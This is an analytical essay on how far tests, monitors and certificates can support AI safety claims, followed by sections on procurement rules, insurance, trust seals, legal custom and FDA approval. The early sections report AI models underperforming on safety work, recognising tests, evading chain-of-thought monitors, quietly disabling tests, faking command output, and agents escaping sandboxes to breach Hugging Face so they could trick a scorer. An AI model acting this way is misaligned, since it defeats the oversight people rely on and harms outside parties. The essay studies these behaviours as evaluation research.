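A test of dangerous abilities shows what a model can do only if the model tries. GPT-6 Astra did not always try when its work concerned safety. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes an OpenAI report on sessions in which Astra abandoned working solutions and complained of obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks. Astra met about 16% of the hidden marking criteria when OpenAI described the task as capabilities work, and about 10% when OpenAI described it as safety research.

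In most of the original sessions, the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) contained no obvious decision to do worse. OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. Marcus Williams, quoted by thezvi, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks the model may find such tasks dubious but not want to refuse them openly.

For a safety claim, the six-point shortfall matters more than the motive behind it. A developer who had set a danger threshold at 13% would have judged the model harmless, even though it could reach 16%. Nobody has shown that Astra holds back in this way on tests of weapons knowledge or hacking, but a developer can no longer assume that it doesn't.

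Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without being caught when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. This shows that Astra can sandbag, but not that it is inclined to. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes two possible motives from Anthropic's risk report: a model might be reluctant to behave dishonestly even in a test, or it might want to improve its chances of release.

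### Whether the model behaves as it would in use

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, has complicated test results for some time. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), special training cut the rate at which the o3 model withheld or distorted relevant information from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI warned that part of the drop might have come from the model getting better at recognising tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

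In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explained that better models are harder to fool because they notice inconsistent answers from simulated tools, data that look synthetic, and obstacles that seem to exist only to tempt them. Newer models may therefore recognize a test setting as artificial even if it seemed realistic to older ones.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar moments in real coding work. Every model did worse in the test, though most people would expect a model to behave better when it knows that someone is watching. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test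 cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

The models' interpretation of the test's purpose seems to explain much of the gap. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they mistook the warning for a malicious instruction that they should resist. In an experiment, Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling agents they were in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong purpose moved their results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and the sample was small, with six models from one company.

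*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in a situation that invited cheating. Adding one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered the rate to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the figures hold, though, a ten-run test of Fable 5.2 would miss the cheating less than 2% of the time without the line and about half the time with it.

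An evaluator cannot correct for awareness by marking every score down, because OpenAI's test made its models look worse than they were, while the added line made Fable look better. The models with higher scores in OpenAI's test also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still rank them. That helps a buyer choosing between two models, but not a regulator who needs to know whether either is below a fixed limit.

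Even how often models recognize tests is uncertain, because the easiest way to measure it is to count how often they mention being tested. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have recognized the test less often, or it may have recognized it just as often and mentioned it less.

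### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes, virtual computers that restrict what a program can reach, and had not given them internet access or a way to communicate with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet, and they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

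METR (2026) and Redwood Research, which studies the risks of misaligned AI, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The most common reason the agents gave in their reasoning was to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could trick it.

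The assumption that agents are isolated matters for the statistics as well as for security, because the usual formulas treat each trial as independent. But the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours and shared it. Results from 1,200 agents that share their answers may provide little more evidence about ability than results from one.

The records were also less reliable than evaluators tend to assume. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately faked a command's output. Greenblatt says these were trial runs that were easy to notice, and the investigators did not see the agents succeed in altering the original records. Even so, anyone who uses a transcript as evidence now has to explain why the agent could not have edited it.

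Faulty tasks contributed to the incident too. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. When agents could not solve a task honestly, they kept looking for other ways to solve it, some of which were increasingly risky.

The tested system also differed from the one customers use, because OpenAI had left out protections that it applies to its public products. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during such tests, and found that ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but the seller of the invoice agent writes its own instructions for the same model and cannot claim that reduction without testing for it.

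Afterwards OpenAI raised its own requirements for evidence. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. It delayed its largest planned training run while it used smaller runs to check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It also kept many other jobs paused until it had moved them to more secure environments.

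The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, whether the agents tried to deceive people, and whether OpenAI's remedies would address the cause. OpenAI has answered the first question itself. It found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. The investigation by METR and Redwood cannot confirm that the remedies work, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards and the planned remedies.

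### Several weak sources

Developers can accept all these problems and reply that they never rely on a single test. Anthropic says it will keep parallel lines of argument. OpenAI combines fixed tests, observation of real work, and auditing agents, which are AI systems given a large amount of computing power to search for misbehaviour. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records to replace lost data.

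Combining several sources of evidence strengthens a safety claim if the sources fail independently. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, and a model must pass three tests, each of which catches only 30% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. The chance that a model that passes all three is dangerous is about 4.3%, compared with 7.6% after one test, though about 14% of safe models fail at least one of the three. But if dangerous models recognise all three tests by the same signs, the second and third tests catch almost none of the dangerous models that the first one missed, and the chance stays close to 7.6%.

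Many of the available sources probably share that weakness. OpenAI also tests models by letting them continue real conversations with the identifying details removed. This is more realistic than an invented task, but a language model has to simulate the tools, and its mistakes can reveal that they are simulated. Auditing agents also work in artificial settings, and they search until they find something, so they can show that a failure is possible but not how often it would happen.

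Using different testers makes the evidence somewhat more independent, but they may not measure the same thing. Gray Swan, a startup that pays for its own public assessments, measured how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and more than 50% for two models from SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind. On peralice's benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. A safety case could therefore give a very different impression of Opus 5.5 depending on which result it quoted.

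### Evidence from inside the model

A model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it works, can show something that the model leaves out of its written reasoning. Such evidence would be valuable because it fails for different reasons than behavioural tests do. Anthropic already collects some. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the activations reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made.

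cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of the transcripts scored at least 6, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The company published little or nothing about which way those choices went. If awareness made the model more careful in 43% of the audit, the audit flatters it. If awareness made the model behave as it did in OpenAI's test of warnings, the audit may be too harsh. Anthropic could estimate the effect by weakening the internal signal, repeating the same scenarios and comparing the results.

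Nobody has ground truth to check such readings against either. When a tool detects no awareness, the model may have had none or the tool may have missed it. Anthropic concedes that its methods are imperfect and that models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe. Until someone measures how often these tools miss awareness that is present, the value of a clean reading, like that of a clean test, depends on an unknown *d*.

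### Monitoring in use

Real work gives a model less reason to suspect a test, and it reveals failures that testers did not think of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described novel failures that appeared when staff used a model for long tasks. Tests before internal use had missed these failures, and the company paused access. Outsiders can also study real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success, each in about 2% of sessions. In some cases, the agent reasoned that it should not disable a test and then quietly disabled it.

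A case like that is easy to recognise because the agent wrote its reasoning down. Such cases are harder to recognise with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put anything incriminating in it. When researchers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, which calls the drop in monitorability "a substantial decrease". According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Astra's successor is even better at evasion in some tests and shows more signs of evaluation awareness.

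OpenAI replies that these results come mainly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. This is reassuring only if the monitors still detect as large a share of misbehaviour as before. If they caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, the flags would halve without any change in behaviour. METR had warned of this in June. It said Sol's open cheating was reassuring because it showed that OpenAI could detect misalignment, and that far fewer visible faults in a later model might worry it more. An evaluator would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems to tell whether a model was behaving better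 or hiding its misbehaviour better.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who once worked on governance at OpenAI, fears that competitors will go further than Astra with designs that make a model's reasoning harder to read. Fortune (2026) reports that he urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Such a standard would at least let an evaluator state how much a monitor could be expected to detect.

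Monitoring also depends on how people respond to alerts. On 27 June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a security tool warned OpenAI of suspicious activity by its agents. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also says its current monitors would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight from the same incident, so this result may overstate how quickly it would notice a different one.

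Evidence from customers' use of a model is not available until after release. Before then, the developer can observe only its own staff using it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its researchers may use a model differently from customers.

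## What buyers ask for, and what a certificate tells them

A firm that wants to buy the invoice agent knows much less about it than the developer does. It cannot examine the model's activations or training data, and it has no time to run 30,000 trials before signing. It can read what the vendor sends, which is usually a system card, some security paperwork and perhaps a certificate. A careless vendor can send similar documents, so the firm needs to know which ones a careless vendor would struggle to get.

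### Lemons and signals

The economist George Akerlof described the basic problem in 1970, using second-hand cars. Suppose half the invoice agents on sale are safe and half are unsafe, and buyers cannot tell them apart. A safe agent is worth $100,000 to a buyer and costs its vendor $80,000 to supply. An unsafe one is worth $40,000 and costs $30,000. Buyers will pay at most the average value, $70,000. At that price the vendors of safe agents would lose $10,000 on each sale, so they leave the market. Buyers then realise that only unsafe agents remain and cut their offers to $40,000. A buyer and a vendor would both gain from trading a safe agent at $90,000, but no such sale takes place.

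A certificate might bring the safe vendors back. In 1973 Michael Spence analyzed signals of this kind, using the example of job applicants who get a degree to impress employers. He showed that a signal is informative only if it is harder or more expensive to get for those who lack the quality than for those who have it.

In the example, a vendor gains $60,000 on a sale if the buyer believes its agent is safe. Suppose a certificate costs any vendor $10,000, which covers a fee and policies written by a consultant. Vendors with safe agents and vendors with unsafe ones will both buy it. Half the certified agents are still unsafe, so a buyer learns nothing from the certificate.

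A test that unsafe agents usually fail can cost a vendor more to pass if its agent is unsafe. Suppose each attempt costs $10,000, safe agents pass nine times in ten, and unsafe agents pass once in ten. A vendor that keeps trying until it passes will spend about $11,000 on average if its agent is safe and $100,000 if it is unsafe. The vendor with the unsafe agent would spend $100,000 to gain $60,000, so it won't try.

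A high fee deters repeated attempts only if the vendor has few customers. With 50 customers, one certificate brings in an extra $3 million, and the unsafe vendor will pay for ten attempts. Software vendors nearly always use the same certificate for many customers, so a high fee is poor protection. The certifier has to limit the number of attempts or publish the failures. If each vendor gets one attempt, a certified agent in this example has a 90% chance of being safe.

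### ISO 42001, SOC 2 and AIUC-1

To get an ISO 42001 certificate for its AI procedures, a company has to set a policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities to named staff, and audit itself. It largely chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. A certification body reviews the paperwork, then checks whether staff follow it, and normally returns every year during a three-year cycle.

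Certifiers are fairly open about the standard's limits. ISO Quality Services (2026) tells customers that it "isn't a standard for AI tools" and does not explain how to build a model. BSI, the British standards body, notes that following the standard does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation. But DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* could easily give buyers a different impression, because it presents the certificate as proof of a company's "commitment to safe, responsible and ethical" AI.

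Buyers should read the scope statement first. The sample statements in Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* specify the company's role and what it delivers, so a vendor with five products might hold a certificate that covers only one. Who issued the certificate also matters. Since 2025, a companion standard, ISO 42006, has set requirements for certifiers, including competence in AI, according to EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025).

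American software buyers have asked for SOC 2 reports for years. An accounting firm examines a vendor's controls over security and, if the vendor chooses, over availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing accuracy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the accountants also test whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year. The buyer can normally read the whole report under a confidentiality agreement, including any tests the vendor failed, so it is more useful than a certificate alone. For the invoice agent, a clean report might establish that few engineers can see the firm's bank details. The buyer would learn little from it about how often the agent alters a payment, unless the vendor had included processing accuracy and had a control that measured it.

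In 2025, a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, an attempt to certify the agent itself. A reseller's listing, Cabahu's *axigetik*, lists 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory controls and 65 optional ones. AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate, while accredited auditors such as Schellman collect evidence about the company's controls. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the tests look for invented facts, leaked data, unsafe use of tools, harmful outputs and prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads. Sensiba, another accredited auditor, says that the agent must be tested with thousands of hostile prompts and that an auditor reviews its production code and logs.

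| | ISO 42001 | SOC 2 Type 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How a company manages its AI | Controls over a service and its data | An AI agent and the controls around it |
| Who checks | A certification body | An accounting firm | AIUC and an accredited auditor |
| Tests of the agent's behaviour | None required | Only if one of the controls involves them | Thousands of hostile prompts |
| Frequency | Yearly visits | Usually a yearly report | Yearly audit, quarterly tests |
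| What a buyer should ask | Does the scope include this product? | Which controls failed? | Which model and tools did the agent have when tested? |

AIUC-1 is the only one of the three that an agent might fail for being unsafe, which is what Spence's condition requires. But it cannot support a claim like the seller's. By the earlier formula for failure rates, 3,000 prompts without a failure would show only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000 for prompts like those in the test. A supplier could also replace the model the day after a quarterly test.

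AIUC has roles that might conflict. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's staff help a company fix gaps before they run the tests. This probably makes products safer, but it also means AIUC judges whether its own advice worked. A vendor could also learn to pass the test without improving much else. BSI, which audits operational controls for the scheme, calls the result "credible, independent evidence" in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. A buyer could reasonably ask how often applicants have failed.

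### What American agencies must ask for

The United States government is a large enough customer to set its own terms. Its current rules for buying language models come mainly from OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget. It is about truthful answers and political neutrality, but a buyer concerned about safety would want many of the same documents. Agencies have to request four things from a vendor:

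- the acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate uses from inappropriate ones
- a model, system or data card that summarises training, known risks, safeguards and test scores
- guides or tutorials that help staff use the model properly
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles.

An agency may ask for more if the planned use justifies it. It can request system prompts (a model's standing instructions), the types of output that filters block, the results and methods of bias tests, and any changes a reseller made. Where practicable, it should avoid demanding the model's weights. The memorandum also tells agencies to make the relevant requirements material to payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach.

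Hickok (2026) objects that the memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves and leaves existing contracts under weak scrutiny. The first objection is hard to rebut, because the large developers already publish usage policies and system cards, and even a careless one can meet a request for them without extra work. The documents do at least give the agency written statements that it can hold the vendor to.

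A separate memorandum, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires the buyer to do some of the work. Before an agency uses AI for decisions that greatly affect people's rights or safety, it must test the system and write an impact assessment. It must also monitor the system afterwards.

The Defense Department issued its own contract language in October 2026. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that officials choose which documents to demand according to the risk, and that a contractor has 15 business days to answer a written notice about a doubtful output. Lyskawa (2026) reports in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that the wording is broad, that officials could apply it unevenly, and that it may deter smaller contractors. In Spence's terms, that would be the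 wrong kind of cost, because small vendors would bear it whether or not their products were safe.

### A contract clause about changes

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, put a more demanding clause into force on 19 October 2026. It applies when a language model is a material feature of the purchase and takes in or produces government data. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the agency narrowed the clause after two drafts, for instance by replacing a detailed duty of political neutrality with a duty to make reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity.

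Several of the terms address the risk that the version in use is not the one that was tested. According to The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), a contractor must give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model, and has five business days to pass on a provider's notice that it is withdrawing one. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens the safety guardrails or worsens performance. The contractor has 72 hours to report an incident that may affect government data.

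The clause also gives agencies some evidence of how the model behaves in use. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the model must come with commercially reasonable means for people to oversee it, intervene and trace what it did. If the model takes intermediate steps, such as searching or using tools, the contractor must provide a summary of the steps the system records. The clause does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

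A company such as the seller of the invoice agent remains responsible under this clause even though another company controls the model. It can give 30 days' notice of a new version only if its supplier warns it in time, so it has a reason to insist on advance warning in its contract with the supplier. This may prove to be one of the clause's more useful effects, because small vendors have otherwise had little power to demand such warning.

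The government can also run its own automated tests, including tests for safety, and can suspend use of the model at any time. The right to test is more useful than another document because the vendor does not choose the questions. But GSA has only reserved the right, and nobody yet knows how often agencies will use it. The Legal 500 notes that, under the clause, a contractor may still rely on attestations, audits or certification materials to show that it vetted its subcontractors.

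### Safety cases in British hospitals

British guidance for public buyers is mostly advice. The government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, sets out principles for departments that buy or build AI. A procurement policy note suggests questions a buyer can ask about a bidder's use of AI, but does not require the bidder to prove anything about safety. But central departments must publish a record of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public, covering each tool's purpose, data, human oversight and risks. A department usually needs its supplier's help to complete the record.

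The National Health Service (NHS) in England asks for much more. Two standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products, require each side to keep its own safety case for health software. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer, who has to be a registered clinician, and produce three main documents:

- a clinical risk management plan, which explains how the organisation will find and control dangers to patients
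- a hazard log, which lists each danger with its likely severity, its likelihood and the controls against it
- a clinical safety case report, which argues that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Suppose a hospital wants software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. One hazard is that the draft omits a penicillin allergy. The manufacturer can measure how often its software omits allergies and can make the allergy field hard to overlook, but the manufacturer cannot know whether doctors in a particular clinic have time to read the draft before signing it. The hospital has to answer that in its own case, perhaps by watching a few clinics, and might decide to keep the software out of its emergency department.

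The NHS arrangement divides the work sensibly. In the invoice example, the seller's argument was weakest where it had to make a claim about a clerk the seller did not employ. Under the NHS arrangement, the buyer would supply that part of the case.

The arrangement still depends on the hospital having someone who can find a weak argument. Unlike the safety case for an oil platform, neither document needs a regulator's acceptance before the software goes into use. A hospital short of staff could copy the manufacturer's hazard log and retitle it as a local assessment. Software that counts as a medical device must also meet the separate rules for devices.

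### What insurers exclude and what they charge

Much of the insurance industry's response to AI has been to exclude AI risks from coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, for use from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted wording that would exclude nearly any claim connected with AI from some of its liability policies. A firm that buys the invoice agent therefore can't assume that its own policies would cover a mistake without checking them.

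Some insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re has offered insurance against models that perform worse than promised since 2018, and it examines a model before setting a price. AIUC links its certificate to insurance through Lloyd's of London. *AIUC-1*, Zeno.FM's interview with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and an auditor from Schellman, claims in its summary that this gives the tester a stake in the result. The size of that stake depends on how much of a loss AIUC, rather than the Lloyd's insurers, would bear.

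Insurers publish little about the evidence they demand, but a buyer can learn something from the price they charge. Suppose a firm processes 24,000 invoices a year, worth $5,000 each on average. If the agent's alterations get past the clerk in 1 of 100,000 invoices, as the seller claims, the firm should lose about $1,200 a year. An insurer that wants $20,000 a year to cover this loss may doubt the seller's figure. It may also be worried about fraud, or be charging more because it has little experience with this kind of risk, so the firm should ask it to explain the price.

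### Seals on untrustworthy websites

No published experiment seems to have given business buyers different kinds of safety evidence for AI systems and recorded which systems they bought. Surveys that ask managers what they value would be weaker evidence, because people can easily say they value safety. For now, the claim that a safety case or a certificate wins customers rests mainly on the word of those who sell them.

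The nearest evidence comes from online shopping, and it is rather discouraging. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) cites earlier research in which shops with a seal of approval on a price comparison site could charge more without losing customers. Edelman then looked at whether sites with such seals deserved the trust.

The study checked about half a million popular websites against the member lists of two certifiers, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine. It measured trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose machines gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. The machines also installed each site's downloads on isolated computers and checked for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

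| Group of sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a shopper's confidence only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones. Edelman found the opposite for TRUSTe, whose seal appeared on about 1.7 in every 1,000 trustworthy sites and 3.8 in every 1,000 untrustworthy ones. The difference remained when he allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

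BBBOnLine's members did better than average, but only three of the 287 sites were bad, so the difference may be due to chance. Among the sites with forms or downloads, the published estimate for BBBOnLine is negative, though again not statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence that a lax seal can attract the wrong applicants, but only weak evidence that a stricter one works.

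The two certifiers charged similar fees, up to $7,999 a year at TRUSTe and $7,000 at BBBOnLine, so price does not explain the difference. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. BBBOnLine also required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, which would have been harder for a dishonest shop.

TRUSTe (2006) had already rejected an early version of the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed on average and that every certified site had to change something before it was certified. But a failure rate doesn't show that the right applicants failed. Edelman reports that TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in ten years. TRUSTe had also received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change its practices.

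A better defence of TRUSTe is that its rules concerned privacy, so a site could send people hundreds of emails a week and still comply. The seal may have accurately shown that a site followed those rules, while shoppers took it as a general sign of honesty. A buyer makes the same mistake by treating an ISO 42001 certificate as evidence that an agent is safe.

Edelman suggests that worthless seals survived because some shoppers learn slowly and others never check, so sites still had a reason to pay for them. TRUSTe's early members were mostly respectable companies, and later applicants benefited from the reputation those companies had given the seal. Edelman estimates that the share of untrustworthy members rose from 1.8% in January 2000 to 3.4% in January 2006. He had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when he tested them, so the trend is less certain than the main result.

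AI certificates could follow the same course. Anthropic announced its ISO 42001 certification in January 2025. Anthropic's reputation gives the certificate some credibility with buyers who have never read the standard, and a much less careful company can now apply for the same one.

### Keeping AI certificates informative

Edelman considers several remedies for web seals, and most would suit AI certification too. TRUSTe's terms told shoppers not to rely on its certificates, and a certifier has less reason to be careful if it expects nobody to rely on its work. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable when they fail to take reasonable care. A buyer of AI can check a certifier's terms for the same disclaimer, or demand a guarantee backed by insurance.

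Regulators could also require certifiers to publish complaints. For AI agents, a list of failed applications and withdrawn certificates would help even more. Certifiers have a commercial reason to keep that list private, so they probably won't publish it unless a rule or a large customer requires them to.

BBBOnLine, which checked applicants strictly, had a backlog of applications, reported only 631 certificates, and later closed its privacy scheme to new members. A strict certifier for AI could fail in the same way while lenient competitors grew. A buyer as large as GSA could prevent this by accepting only certificates that involve tests of the product, but its clause lets contractors rely on audit and certification materials in general.

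Somebody must also repeat Edelman's comparison for AI agents, because otherwise buyers cannot know whether certified agents are safer than uncertified ones. A study would need about 700 agents of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one he found for TRUSTe. AIUC-1 is so new that it is unlikely to have that many certified agents soon. Researchers could use fewer agents if they measured how often each one fails instead of classifying each as good or bad. GSA's right to run automated tests would let it collect these failure rates for the comparison, if it also recorded which certificates each vendor held.

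## How one accepted safety case sets expectations for the next

If the US General Services Administration accepts a certificate from one vendor, smaller buyers may copy its choice to avoid evaluating the system themselves. A decision about one system can then become the standard for hundreds of others. Company practice can also become a standard when legislators write it into law or when courts compare a defendant with its industry. Regulators approve some products because they resemble older ones, and companies copy rivals that seem to be winning staff or customers.

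### From company policies to law

The safety frameworks that several laws now require were voluntary at first. METR proposed them in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind the next May. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined afterwards. The signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework.

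The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 then built on these documents. The table shows what became of their main elements.

| Element | Company frameworks that include it (of 12) | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Measurable risk tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached | The developer describes its thresholds |
| Security for model weights | 11 | The developer must protect them | The developer describes its security |
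| Safeguards on released models | 12 | The developer must apply them | The developer describes them |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | The developer continues only if it judges the risk acceptable | No promise to halt |
| Updates to the framework | 12 | Yearly review | Yearly review, with published reasons for material changes |

Of all the elements in the table, the promise to stop had the least support among companies and also fared worst in law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that legislators in New York and Illinois then used California's SB 53 as their model. New York lowered its standard to come closer to SB 53, dropping its own ban on releasing dangerous models, whereas Illinois built on SB 53 by adding a yearly audit.

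Legislators have good reason to start from existing practice, because a company can't easily call a requirement impossible when its competitors already meet it. But the law then omits whatever the companies left out. Under SB 53, developers must also describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", so the industry can change what the law covers without another vote. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect California's early choices to shape how the state handles AI risk for years.

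### What other companies do, as evidence in court

In March 1928, two tugs were each towing three barges of coal up the American east coast when a storm sank the last barge in each line. Radio forecasts would have persuaded the captains to take shelter. But the tugs' owner had supplied no radios, and the captains' own sets did not work, according to Open Casebook's *T.J. Hooper v. Northern Barge Corp*. Tug companies had no general custom of supplying radios.

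The tug owner lost anyway. In the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), excerpted by the economist Jim Whitney, Judge Learned Hand noted that only one line equipped its tugs with radios, but that a suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but thought that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged". Later courts have followed him. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* (1932) lists a 1974 Washington State decision that found eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although their profession did not require the test.

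Custom can also count against a defendant. Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters* includes Vincent Trimarco's suit against his landlord over injuries from a bathtub enclosure made of ordinary glass. Shatterproof glass was becoming standard by then, and a jury awarded him $240,000. In 1982, New York's highest court held that a jury could treat the custom as evidence, but not conclusive evidence, of what was reasonable. It ordered a new trial because of a separate error.

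Frontier AI has so few developers that two or three of them could create an industry custom. If OpenAI and Anthropic both let outside evaluators work inside their companies, an injured person's lawyer could cite that practice against a third developer that refuses. The defence that every other developer was equally careless should fail under *The T.J. Hooper*.

It may still work in practice, because a court that ignores custom needs another way to decide which precautions are reasonable. In a 1947 case about a different barge, Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it prevents. Suppose a check on the invoice agent costs $2,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100,000 fraud from 5% to 1%. It prevents an expected $4,000 of losses a year, so a firm that goes without it is negligent even if no competitor has one. But nobody can supply such figures for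 a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, so a judge will probably rely on what other developers do.

### Approval by comparison

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most medical devices by comparing them with older ones. Under the 510(k) route, the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already lawfully on sale. *Harmonizing Safety and Speed* (2024) explains that the two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must leave the new device as safe and effective as the old one. A device cleared this way can then serve as the predicate for another.

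Comparing a new device with an old one avoids a lot of repeated work. The maker of a slightly better thermometer can rely on what everyone already knows about thermometers. But this route has the weakness of any comparative argument, because it's possible that nobody ever decided the old device was good enough. The Supreme Court remarked in 1996 that the process is "focused on equivalence, not safety".

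Kim (2026) reports in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* that 1,195 of 1,247 medical AI devices in the United States, or 96%, reached the market this way. Kim objects that the FDA groups devices by purpose and largely ignores how they work. As a result, software that uses deep learning to find the edges of organs gets the same risk rating as a tool for adjusting an image's brightness.

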